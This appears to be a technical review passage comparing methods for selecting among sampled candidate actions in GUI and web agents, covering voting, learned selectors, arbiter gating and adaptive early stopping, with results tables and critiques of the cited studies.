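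Fan and colleagues compared selectors on six sets of recorded steps from phones, websites and desktop programs. All selectors chose from the same nine candidates, and the table gives average step success in percent.

| Model proposing the actions | Greedy action | Majority vote | Bel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 60.7 | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.7 | 48.3 | 58.8 |
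| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 |

For the two GUI-R1 models, voting gained less than one point, while Bel gained 4.7 and 2.8. Bel's 12.1-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-3B was partly due to formatting errors in that model's greedy answers. Depending on the test set, the scoring program couldn't read between 17% and 43% of them as actions. Taking the first well-formed candidate whenever this happened raised success from 46.7% to 50.4%. On steps where the greedy answer was well formed, Bel gained 6.6 points.

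With Qwen3-VL-235B, by far the largest of the four models, most of the improvement came from voting. Region voting, which pools nearby clicks, reached 72.7%, 0.3 points below Bel. A developer with a strong model may get nearly the same benefit from a better way of counting votes, without a separate selector.

Fan and colleagues also reported coverage on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks. The last two columns show what share of the gap between greedy success and coverage each method closed.

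| Model | Greedy | Vote | Bel | Coverage | Gap closed by vote | Gap closed by Bel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.0 | 42.5 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 18% | 51% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 47.8 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 68.1 | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 6% | 70% |

Even the better selector, Jev, left 30% to 72% of the gap open because it often scored a wrong action highest. On the six main test sets, at steps where GUI-R1-3B had proposed both right and wrong actions, Jev scored a right one highest 67.6% of the time. An open 8-billion-parameter model given the same marked screenshots did so 62.1% of the time, and GUI-Critic-R1, a model trained to criticise screen actions, did so 49.0% of the time.

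Majority voting helped Bel little at any number of samples. The agent's gain from best-of-N selection grew with each doubling from one to eight samples, but not from eight to sixteen. Best-of-N therefore also has diminishing returns, which set in at about eight samples for this agent.

Jev recovered significantly more of the gain when the action was drawn on the screenshot than when it received the screenshot with the click given only as a pair of coordinates. Without the screenshot, it recovered very little. In one example, an agent looking for travel options had tapped "Search" while the destination was still Beijing instead of Rome. That action seems sensible when described in text, and the mistake is visible only in the screenshot.

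These recorded test sets count only one action as right at each step, so a useful alternative can score as an error. They also accept clicks up to 14% of the screen away from the recorded one, so a misplaced click can count as right. Neither problem affects the comparison on live tasks.

### Live tasks

Fan and colleagues ran two other models in Android emulators on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and on their version of MiniWoB++, which has 92 small interface tasks. They ran each method on every task three times, and a program checked the results. They kept the thresholds chosen for GUI-R1-3B using recorded steps.

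| Model and benchmark | Bel's lead over voting in task success (95% interval) | Stops overruled by vote | Stops overruled by Bel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 6.6 to 13.5 points | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniWoB++ | 5.4 to 15.6 points | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.9 to 11.5 points | 9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniWoB++ | 0.7 to 10.1 points | 25% | 92% |

Bel also improved significantly on greedy actions in all four settings. These results are stronger evidence than the recorded ones because they measure completed tasks and allow any valid route.

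The last two columns help explain the lead. They cover steps where the greedy action would have ended the task but at least one other candidate would have continued it. An agent that stops too early can't recover, and voting rarely prevented this because most samples usually chose to stop too. In one MiniWoB++ episode, the greedy action was to press "Submit" while a requested word was still unticked. Jev gave that action a low score, the agent ticked the word first, and the task succeeded.

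Selection couldn't help when all the sampled actions were the same. In the Bel runs of Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, there were 248 steps where the greedy action was to stop, and at 154 of them the samples included no alternative. Some of those stops were presumably right, but a better selector couldn't have corrected the others without more varied candidates.

### When a selector does worse than no selector

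Some selectors in the same experiments lowered success. GUI-Actor's verifier is a model that judges whether a click lands on the intended target. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, it reduced GUI-R1-3B's step success from 38.0% to 35.9% and GUI-R1-7B's from 47.8% to 45.3%. A click can land where the agent intended and still be the wrong action, and this verifier doesn't assess actions such as typing.

Fan and colleagues also tested models that point at places in a robot's camera image. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the greedy point was right 56.1% of the time, and majority voting scored 56.0%. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 52.2% and Bel scored 60.4%. Coverage was 76.5%, so every selector missed some correct points among the candidates. The judge had helped the two smallest screen models, so a selector that works for one agent may harm another.

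A selector can also be inexpensive. Scoring the candidates for 1,000 steps, with an average of 4.7 distinct actions per step, cost $0.83 with Jev and $34.93 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that involve several apps, GUI-R1-3B's step success was 44.4% with Jev and 41.5% with Claude. Majority voting already requires generating the candidates, so switching to selection adds only the cost of scoring them.

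### Selecting among complete runs

An agent can also finish several runs before a selector chooses one. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter agent on BFCL v3, which measures the use of software functions, and on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Coverage rose clearly up to 16 runs on BFCL v3 and up to 8 on SWE-bench Verified, but most selectors gave small or inconsistent gains.

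One of those selectors was a language model that compared runs in a knockout tournament. It did fairly well with two runs but worse with larger pools, and using a larger model as the judge didn't help substantially. Larger pools require more rounds, and the judge can eliminate a correct run in any of them. If a judge prefers a correct run to a wrong one 80% of the time, a single correct run among sixteen survives all four rounds only 41% of the time. Sampling sixteen runs instead of two therefore helps only if it makes the pool much more likely to contain a correct run.

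The best selector in *Klear-AgentForge* didn't judge the runs at all. It used the model's token probabilities to calculate the confidence at each token,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{1}{q_{ij}}.$$

Here $q_{i1}, \ldots, q_{ik}$ are the probabilities of the model's top $k$ choices for token $i$, and $k is typically 100$. The value is high when the model is sure of the next token, because the other choices then have tiny probabilities. The program averaged this value over each run and picked the run with the highest average.

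Selecting a run by the model's confidence in the agent's own output scored 76.7% with 16 runs on BFCL v3 and 45.2% with 8 runs on SWE-bench Verified. These scores were 5 to 6 points above the agent's main results without selection, 71.5% and 39.4%, but still clearly below coverage. On the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, selecting by the model's confidence in the text that tools had returned scored 49.3%, compared with 52.0% for confidence in the agent's own output.

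Li and colleagues found a similar gap on a wider range of tasks. The table shows their average results for five models on two kinds of task that end in an answer. In the pairwise method, the agent's own model compared two runs at a time and kept the one it judged better.

| Tasks | One run | Coverage, 4 runs | Vote, 4 runs | Pairwise selection, 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
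| Reasoning over long documents | 38.0% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 42.7% |

For DeepSeek-R1 on the reasoning tasks, increasing the number of runs from one to four raised coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct run, from 46.7% to 61.3%. Over the same range, the accuracy of pairwise selection fell from 46.7% to 44.0%. That is a drop of only two tasks out of 75, but coverage grew by 11 tasks and the selector did not turn this gain into higher accuracy.

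The voting figures seem too high. With two runs, the vote should always return the first answer, because either both runs agree or the tie-breaking rule picks the first, so accuracy should be the same as for one run. But on the search tasks it rose from 19.1% to an average of 22.1%, and it rose for all five models. A language model grouped the answers and counted the votes, so it may sometimes have selected an answer by judging its correctness instead of by counting. The table is therefore weak evidence that counting votes beats pairwise selection.

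Li and colleagues also report majority results for programming, but for these they checked whether most runs passed the tests. An agent that knew which runs passed could return one of them, so these figures don't measure a voting method that would be useful in practice.

Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. It read one run at a time and decided whether the answer was correct. It accepted about 84% of the correct runs on the reasoning tasks but about a third on the search tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models are better at assessing solutions that resemble their own. The type of task probably matters too, because a judge can recheck a calculation by reading it but can't confirm an obscure fact from a run that contains little evidence for it.

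Selection among runs worked better in the GAIA test from *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*. A language model choosing among four runs achieved over half of the gain that a perfect selector would have, while majority voting achieved less than a tenth. In all of these experiments, success after selection stayed below coverage, which is the success rate of a perfect selector, but whether a vote or a judge came closer to it varied.

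### Choosing before or after the action

A selector that chooses among actions has to predict their effects. It can inspect the screen, the task and the proposed click, but not the page the click will open. If it chooses among complete runs instead, it can check the results by running a program's tests, looking for a file or reading the final state of a database. Where a reliable test exists, the agent can return any run that passes, so its success rate matches its coverage, the share of tasks that at least one run solves.

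That advantage disappears if the only available check is a model's judgment, as in most of the experiments on complete runs above. The advantage also depends on having a copy of the environment for every run, which is easy to provide for a folder of code but seldom possible for a live website.

Choosing at every step can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a task has 15 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and any error is fatal. A single run succeeds 21% of the time. With three complete runs and a perfect final test, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Sampling three candidates at each step uses the same number of model calls, and with a perfect selector the agent succeeds 98.5% of the time, because it no longer needs all 15 right actions to occur in the same run.

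But step selection needs a very accurate selector. If it picks a wrong action at 3% of the steps where a right one is available, task success falls from 98.5% to 62%. At 5%, it falls to 46%, which is lower than with three complete runs and a final test. The 5% threshold is specific to this example, and an agent that can undo its mistakes could tolerate more errors.

A developer can combine the two by trying each candidate action in a copy of the environment and scoring the resulting state. The selector then doesn't have to predict what each action will do, but it still has to estimate whether the new state is closer to completing the task.

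For steps with known right actions, a developer can compare the methods on saved candidates before building either into an agent. The developer can first calculate the difference between coverage and the vote's step success. If the difference is small, even a perfect selector would add little. Otherwise, the developer can score the same candidates with a possible selector and count how many of the vote's errors it corrects and how many right actions it replaces with wrong ones. Setting Bel's thresholds in this way took few labelled examples. With 100 tasks instead of 1,016, the average loss was 0.3 to 0.4 points, and no choice of thresholds did worse than the greedy action.

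## Deciding when to stop sampling or use another selector

A program can choose the number of candidates and the selector at each step. After the first few votes, it can execute the leading action, sample more candidates, or pass the decision to another selector. It makes sense to consider the options in that order. More candidates are wasted if the vote is already settled, but a few more may be enough to settle a close vote. Another selector is the better choice when the vote stays close or the leading action is often wrong.

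### Stopping when the vote is settled

Some votes are over before the last candidate arrives. Suppose the developer allows at most N candidates, and after $t$ of them the leading action has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. The leading action can no longer lose if

$$n_1 > n_2 + (N - t).$$

With N = 10, sampling can stop once six candidates are identical, because any other action could get at most four votes. The program then executes the same action that the full vote would have chosen, so the rule saves calls without affecting success. All ten candidates agreed at about 40% of the steps that Lee and colleagues recorded. Stopping at six on those steps alone would have saved 16% of all candidates.

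In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on single questions put to nine different models. Average accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and the system made an average of 5.84 calls per question instead of nine. Part of that reduction came from first asking the models that had agreed most with the majority on similar questions, which an agent that samples one model repeatedly cannot do.

Stopping earlier requires accepting a small risk. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method by Aggarwal and colleagues, stops once the leading answer is probably the one the model gives most often. It compares only the top two answers and starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely. The probability that the current leader is truly the more common of the two is then

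$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} x^{n_1}(1-x)^{n_2}\,dx}{\int_{0}^{1} x^{n_1}(1-x)^{n_2}\,dx}.$$

If the required probability is 95%, sampling stops at four votes to none, six to one, eight to two or nine to three.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, point out that a developer usually knows more than this. Earlier votes by the same model on similar problems show how lopsided its answers tend to be. If there are two possible actions and the more likely one has probability $p$, the program can stop when the lead reaches

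$$n_1 - n_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of stopping on the less likely action. This is the lead-by-$k$ rule that MAKER used, with $k$ calculated from the risk. For $\delta$ = 0.05, a lead of two is enough at $p$ = 0.9, but $p$ = 0.6 requires a lead of eight. Adaptive-Consistency stops at four votes to none in both cases. At $p$ = 0.6, that gives a confidence of only 84%, instead of the 97% that its own formula reports.

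The program can't tell in advance which kind of step it faces, but it can use how common each kind was in past logs. If three quarters of the steps have $p$ = 0.9 and the rest have $p$ = 0.6, three identical votes give 97% confidence. If the two kinds are equally common, three identical votes give 94% and the program needs a fourth.

With many possible actions, the exact calculation becomes too slow because it must consider every way of matching the observed actions to the known probabilities. Huang and colleagues propose a shortcut that keeps only three counts: votes for the leader, votes for the runner-up, and all other votes combined. For example, eighteen votes split 10, 3, 3, 1 and 1 become 10, 3 and 5. Huang and colleagues prove that, as the required confidence approaches certainty, the shortcut stops sampling as quickly as the exact rule.

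The rule was developed for single answers. Applying it to an agent's actions requires estimating the proportions from that agent's logs, and again whenever the model changes. In all these rules, confidence refers to whether an action is the one the model proposes most often, not whether the action is right.

### TrACE on an agreed step and a contested step

TrACE, the method in *Don't Overthink It*, applies early stopping to each step of an agent. It first samples two candidates. If the leading action has a vote share of at least 0.75, the agent executes it. Otherwise TrACE adds one candidate at a time until the leading share reaches 0.75 or it has sampled the maximum number of candidates, which is four in TrACE-4 and eight in TrACE-8.

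The test environment was MiniHouse, a text game in which the agent moves objects between rooms. Suppose the agent has to move an apple from the kitchen fridge to the bedroom desk, and it has already reached the desk with the apple. The first two candidates are "put apple on desk" and "Put apple on desk." The program ignores capitals and final full stops, so it counts these as the same action. The vote share is therefore 1.0, and the program acts after two calls.

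At an earlier step the agent is in the kitchen and the fridge is closed. The votes arrive as follows:

| Candidate | Action | Leading vote share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open fridge | – | – |
| 2 | go to living room | 0.50 | Sample again |
| 3 | open fridge | 0.67 | Sample again |
| 4 | open fridge | 0.75 | Open the fridge |

If the fourth candidate had been the living room, the vote would have been tied at two each. TrACE-4 would have had to break the tie, while TrACE-8 would have continued sampling.

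Stopping after two matching candidates reduces accuracy only slightly. With two possible actions and random tie-breaking, TrACE-4 chooses the more likely action exactly as often as a full vote of four. Sometimes two early votes for one action would have been followed by two for the other, making a tie. The reverse order is equally likely, so across these cases stopping early picks each action half the time, just as random tie-breaking would. TrACE-8 is less accurate than a full vote of eight. At $p$ = 0.6, it picks the more likely action 68.2% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the full vote, but it uses only 3.9 calls on average.

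The saving also depends on the fixed N the developer would otherwise have used. In the earlier mixture of easy, contested and misleading steps, TrACE-8 would average 3.0 calls per step and choose about 752 right actions per 1,000 steps. A fixed vote of five would choose the same number but use five calls per step. A fixed vote of three would use as many calls as TrACE-8 and choose 749 right actions. Adaptive stopping therefore mostly saves calls that a developer would have wasted by setting N too high.

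### What MiniHouse could test

*Don't Overthink It* compared five agents on 30 MiniHouse tasks, with three runs of each, and on 50 GSM8K problems. The agents used Qwen 2.5 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

| Method | MiniHouse success | Calls per MiniHouse task | GSM8K accuracy | Calls per GSM8K problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 36.7% | 5.9 | 78% | 1.0 |
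| Vote of 4 | 36.7% | 24.7 | 82% | 4.0 |
| Vote of 8 | 36.7% | 46.9 | 84% | 8.0 |
| TrACE-4 | 36.7% | 15.1 | 82% | 2.7 |
| TrACE-8 | 36.7% | 16.3 | 84% | 3.6 |

On MiniHouse, TrACE-8 made 65% fewer calls than an eight-sample majority vote. But the greedy agent was just as successful with about a third as many calls as TrACE-8, so voting had no measurable benefit that TrACE could preserve. An appendix lists a 37.8% success rate for every method except greedy, which differed by one attempt in 90. The model was probably too weak to solve the failed tasks, however many times it voted. On GSM8K, the entire gain from voting was three problems.

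The paper's results for different thresholds are hard to reconcile with its description of the method. With a cap of four, thresholds of 0.75 and 1.0 should behave identically, because any disagreement between the first two candidates leads to four calls. The paper instead reports that a threshold of 1.0 uses about as much compute as a full vote. The code may therefore differ from the written rule.

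Sampling candidates one at a time also takes longer than requesting them together. A developer can shorten the wait by sampling two or three in parallel and, if they disagree, requesting the rest at once.

### Asking an arbiter about close votes

More votes can't help much if the model is almost equally likely to propose two actions, or if it prefers the wrong one. CATTS, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses the vote to decide when to consult an arbiter instead. At each step:

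1. The program samples N candidates and merges equivalent ones.
2. It calculates either the entropy of the votes or one minus the margin.
3. If the result is at or below a threshold, it executes the leading action.
4. Otherwise, an arbiter reads the task, the page, the previous actions and the distinct candidates, and picks one.

The arbiter is the same model as the agent, prompted to prefer actions that make progress, target a relevant element, don't repeat a failed attempt, fit the situation and are possible on the current page.

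The two measures don't select the same steps. With N = 5, the common vote patterns give these values:

| Votes | One minus margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

With a margin threshold of 0.5, the arbiter decides every pattern except the first two. With an entropy threshold of 0.7, the program accepts a three-to-two vote but sends a three-one-one vote to the arbiter, even though the three-to-two vote is closer. The margin is the more sensible measure for finding votes that could easily have gone the other way.

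The main results, again with five candidates per step, were:

| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

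CATTS samples all five candidates before it checks the vote, then makes an extra arbiter call at 40% to 60% of steps. Its lower token count on WebArena-Lite therefore can't come from sampling fewer candidates per step, and the most likely cause is shorter runs. A developer could add early stopping, so that steps with an obvious action use two or three calls and only contested steps use all five and an arbiter, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

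### When the arbiter overrules a clear majority

An arbiter can do harm by overruling a correct vote. In the grocery-shop run, nine of ten candidates correctly proposed scrolling down, but the arbiter picked the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples". The click opened the wrong category and the run failed, whereas a run that followed the vote succeeded.

For that vote, one minus the margin is 0.2, and every margin threshold that Lee and colleagues tried would have kept the scroll. The entropy is 0.33, so an entropy threshold of 0.4 or more would also have kept it. But their best entropy threshold with ten candidates was 0.2, which would have triggered the arbiter and risked the same mistake.

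Lee and colleagues analyzed 495 runs that used an arbiter at every step. The agent completed 46.9% of tasks when the arbiter never overruled a vote with a margin above 0.7, 36.6% when it overruled one such vote, and 29.6% when it overruled two or more. They take this as evidence that overrides cause failures.

The comparison can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the tasks. A run with more steps has more chances for an override, and long runs tend to be ones where the agent is struggling. If the arbiter overruled clear majorities at a random 2% of steps, an override would occur in 15% of 8-step runs and 33% of 20-step runs, even if the overrides did no harm. The 495 runs also cover only 165 tasks, so the reported p-value of 0.026 overstates the certainty. The right test is to restore the page just before each override, continue once with the voted action and once with the arbiter's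 choice, and compare the results.

A second analysis compares the arbiter with voting on tasks of similar average entropy. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than voting where entropy was low and 4 to 6 points better where it was higher. This is better evidence for consulting the arbiter selectively, though a run's average entropy depends partly on how the run went.

### How much the gate adds

The 47.9% is the best of seven results that Lee and colleagues got by trying margin thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on the evaluation tasks themselves. The average of the seven was 45.6%.

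Some of the thresholds are equivalent, so differences between their scores are noise. With five candidates, one minus the margin can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore send the same votes to the arbiter, yet they scored 45.5% and 47.9%. With three candidates, the five thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 all mean that the arbiter decides unless the vote is unanimous, and their scores ranged from 43.0% to 46.1%. Differences of two or three points between thresholds can therefore be due to chance. Each score in the threshold sweep probably comes from a single run, because every score equals a whole number of tasks out of 165, which would rarely happen with averages over three runs.

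A smaller gain does seem real on these tasks. Lee and colleagues tested both measures with 3, 5, 10 and 20 candidates. In all eight combinations, the average score over the thresholds was 0.1 to 4.5 points higher than that of a plain vote with the same number of candidates. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, where five votes did no better than one candidate, CATTS raised success from 34.5% to 40.6%, a gain of ten tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, CATTS scored 44.0%, compared with 42.2% for voting and 43.2% for using an arbiter at every step.

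On Online-Mind2Web, the 11.8-point lead over voting is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The arbiter gained 7.2 of those points without any gate. The gate added the other 4.6, but that gain is only a little more than one standard error and depends on using the best threshold. A developer can be fairly confident that an arbiter beats voting for this agent on these websites, but less confident that using it selectively beats using it every time.

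Fan and colleagues independently tested CATTS on agents that work from screenshots. They chose the threshold on separate development steps, used each agent's own model as the arbiter, and gave CATTS and majority vote the same nine candidates. Step success is an average over six sets of recorded steps, and the two ScreenSpot columns measure whether a single click hits the right target.

| Model | Step success, vote / CATTS | ScreenSpot, vote / CATTS | ScreenSpot-Pro, vote / CATTS |
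|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 61.5% / 61.7% | 84.3% / 83.5% | 30.5% / 28.8% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 65.5% / 65.9% | 87.1% / 86.6% | 31.7% / 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.3% / 51.8% | 66.6% / 62.2% | 14.1% / 11.8% |

CATTS barely improved step success for the two GUI-R1 models, and its clicks were less accurate than those chosen by voting for all three models on both ScreenSpot sets. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, it also trailed voting by 0.2 and 1.4 points for the two GUI-R1 models. The arbiters were small models that received each click as text with coordinates. Fan and colleagues' other selector, Bel, worked significantly better when it was shown the click drawn on the screen. The web experiments used a much larger model to choose among numbered page elements, so these results don't contradict them, but they do show that a gate can't compensate for an inaccurate arbiter.

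A better arbiter may need fewer limits on when it can overrule the vote. In a variant of CATTS, Fan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge as the arbiter instead of the agent's own model, and again used the development steps to choose how large a vote margin had to be for the majority's choice to stand. For both GUI-R1 models, the best setting was to let the judge decide every time. Developers should therefore choose the threshold separately for each pair of agent and arbiter, and the options they test should include always using the arbiter and never using it.

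### More arbiter calls and repeated aggregation

If one arbiter call helps, a developer might ask several times and take a vote among the arbiter's choices. Lee and colleagues tried this with five candidates per step:

| Arbiter calls per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 | 44.2% | 645,000 | 26.3% | 1.4 million |
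| 10 | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 42.0% | 1.4 million | 29.3% | 2.8 million |

The scores rise and fall without a clear trend, as they did with 3, 10 and 20 candidates. As with sampling more candidates, calling the arbiter more times corrects its occasional errors but reinforces any error it usually makes.

In each round of Recursive Self-Aggregation, the model reads a group of candidates and writes improved ones for the next round. The largest version that Lee and colleagues tested used 80 calls per step and completed 43.6% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Sampling ten candidates and making a single arbiter call completed 44.0% with 11 calls per step. Applying Recursive Self-Aggregation to plans instead of actions scored 35.2%, below the 38.8% of an agent that samples only one candidate. Lee and colleagues suggest that the right action depends on facts about the website that rereading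 the same candidates can't reveal.

### Looking for different candidates

No selector can pick a right action that isn't among the candidates. One way to widen the choice is to switch models when the samples disagree. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, divide a budget of samples between models. If all the first model's answers are identical, sampling stops. Otherwise, the program samples the next model and takes a weighted vote over all the answers, giving more weight to models that are consistent and have a good record. With a budget of 16 samples on MathBench, a set of maths questions, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash together scored 79.7%, compared with 75.3% for a vote by Gemini alone, and used 10.5 samples on average. If the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, however, the method accepts it. The experiment also used older models and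 tested only single answers. Switching models when an agent's candidate actions disagree is a reasonable idea, but this experiment didn't test it.

Another approach favours actions unlike those the agent has already taken. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents that fix software bugs. The agents use mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many subnetworks, and the program compares actions by which subnetworks were active. At each step it samples 16 candidates. While the agent is still reading files or running tests, the program executes the candidate least similar to the agent's recent actions. Once at least two candidates propose changing the code, it chooses among those partly by how much they resemble one another.

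On 80 hard tasks, this steering raised the share of runs that ended with any code change to submit from 79% to 94%. A submitted change can still be wrong, and the effect on solved tasks was mixed. On a separate set of about 200 tasks, when the program picked one of four runs at random, the share solved by the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 53.5% without steering to 49.9% with it. Coverage over the four runs also fell, from 71.9% to 65.3%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 50.5% with both steering and a better way of choosing the final run, against 45.4% for an unsteered run picked at random, but the interval for that gain just includes zero.

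Steering an agent toward new actions is best kept for steps where it has clearly stalled, for example when it has repeated an action and the page hasn't changed. The case for steering began with Chen and colleagues' finding that the agent solved 33.8% of tasks in the fifth of runs that repeated themselves least and 5.4% in the fifth that repeated themselves most. But agents repeat themselves when they are stuck on a hard problem, so the repetition may be a symptom of failure more than a cause. When Chen and colleagues compared code changes proposed at the same step, the ones least like the agent's past actions were no more likely to lead to a solution.

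### From the vote pattern to the next action

The table below combines these results for an agent that samples up to five or ten candidates per step. "Evidence" means someone has measured the effect on agents, "calculation" means the claim follows from the arithmetic of voting, and "inference" means the claim is a judgment based on related results.

| Observed pattern | Next action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
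| The runner-up can't catch up within the maximum N | Execute the leading action | Calculation: the full vote would give the same result |
| The first two to four candidates agree, and the action is easy to undo | Execute it | Evidence for fewer calls on MiniHouse; inference that success won't suffer on harder tasks |
| The first candidates disagree | Sample up to the maximum N | Calculation: this helps only if the right action is the more likely one |
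| The vote is still close at the maximum N | Ask an arbiter once | Evidence from Lee and colleagues on web tasks; little or no gain for two of the three models in Fan and colleagues' test |
| One action has nearly all the votes, but an arbiter prefers another | Keep the voted action unless tests have shown the arbiter to be better | Weak evidence: one clear example and a correlation |
| Nearly every candidate is different | Check whether the program is splitting equivalent actions, then use an arbiter or another model | Inference |
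| Candidates agree on an action that has just failed | Exclude that action and sample again | Inference: steering toward new actions had mixed results |
| Candidates agree on a payment, deletion or message | Check the details by a separate test or ask a person | Inference: agreement doesn't rule out a shared error |
| Logs show that the leading action is often wrong at this kind of step | Stop adding votes and use a selector that checks the screen or the result | Evidence from Fan and colleagues for a selector that sees the screen |
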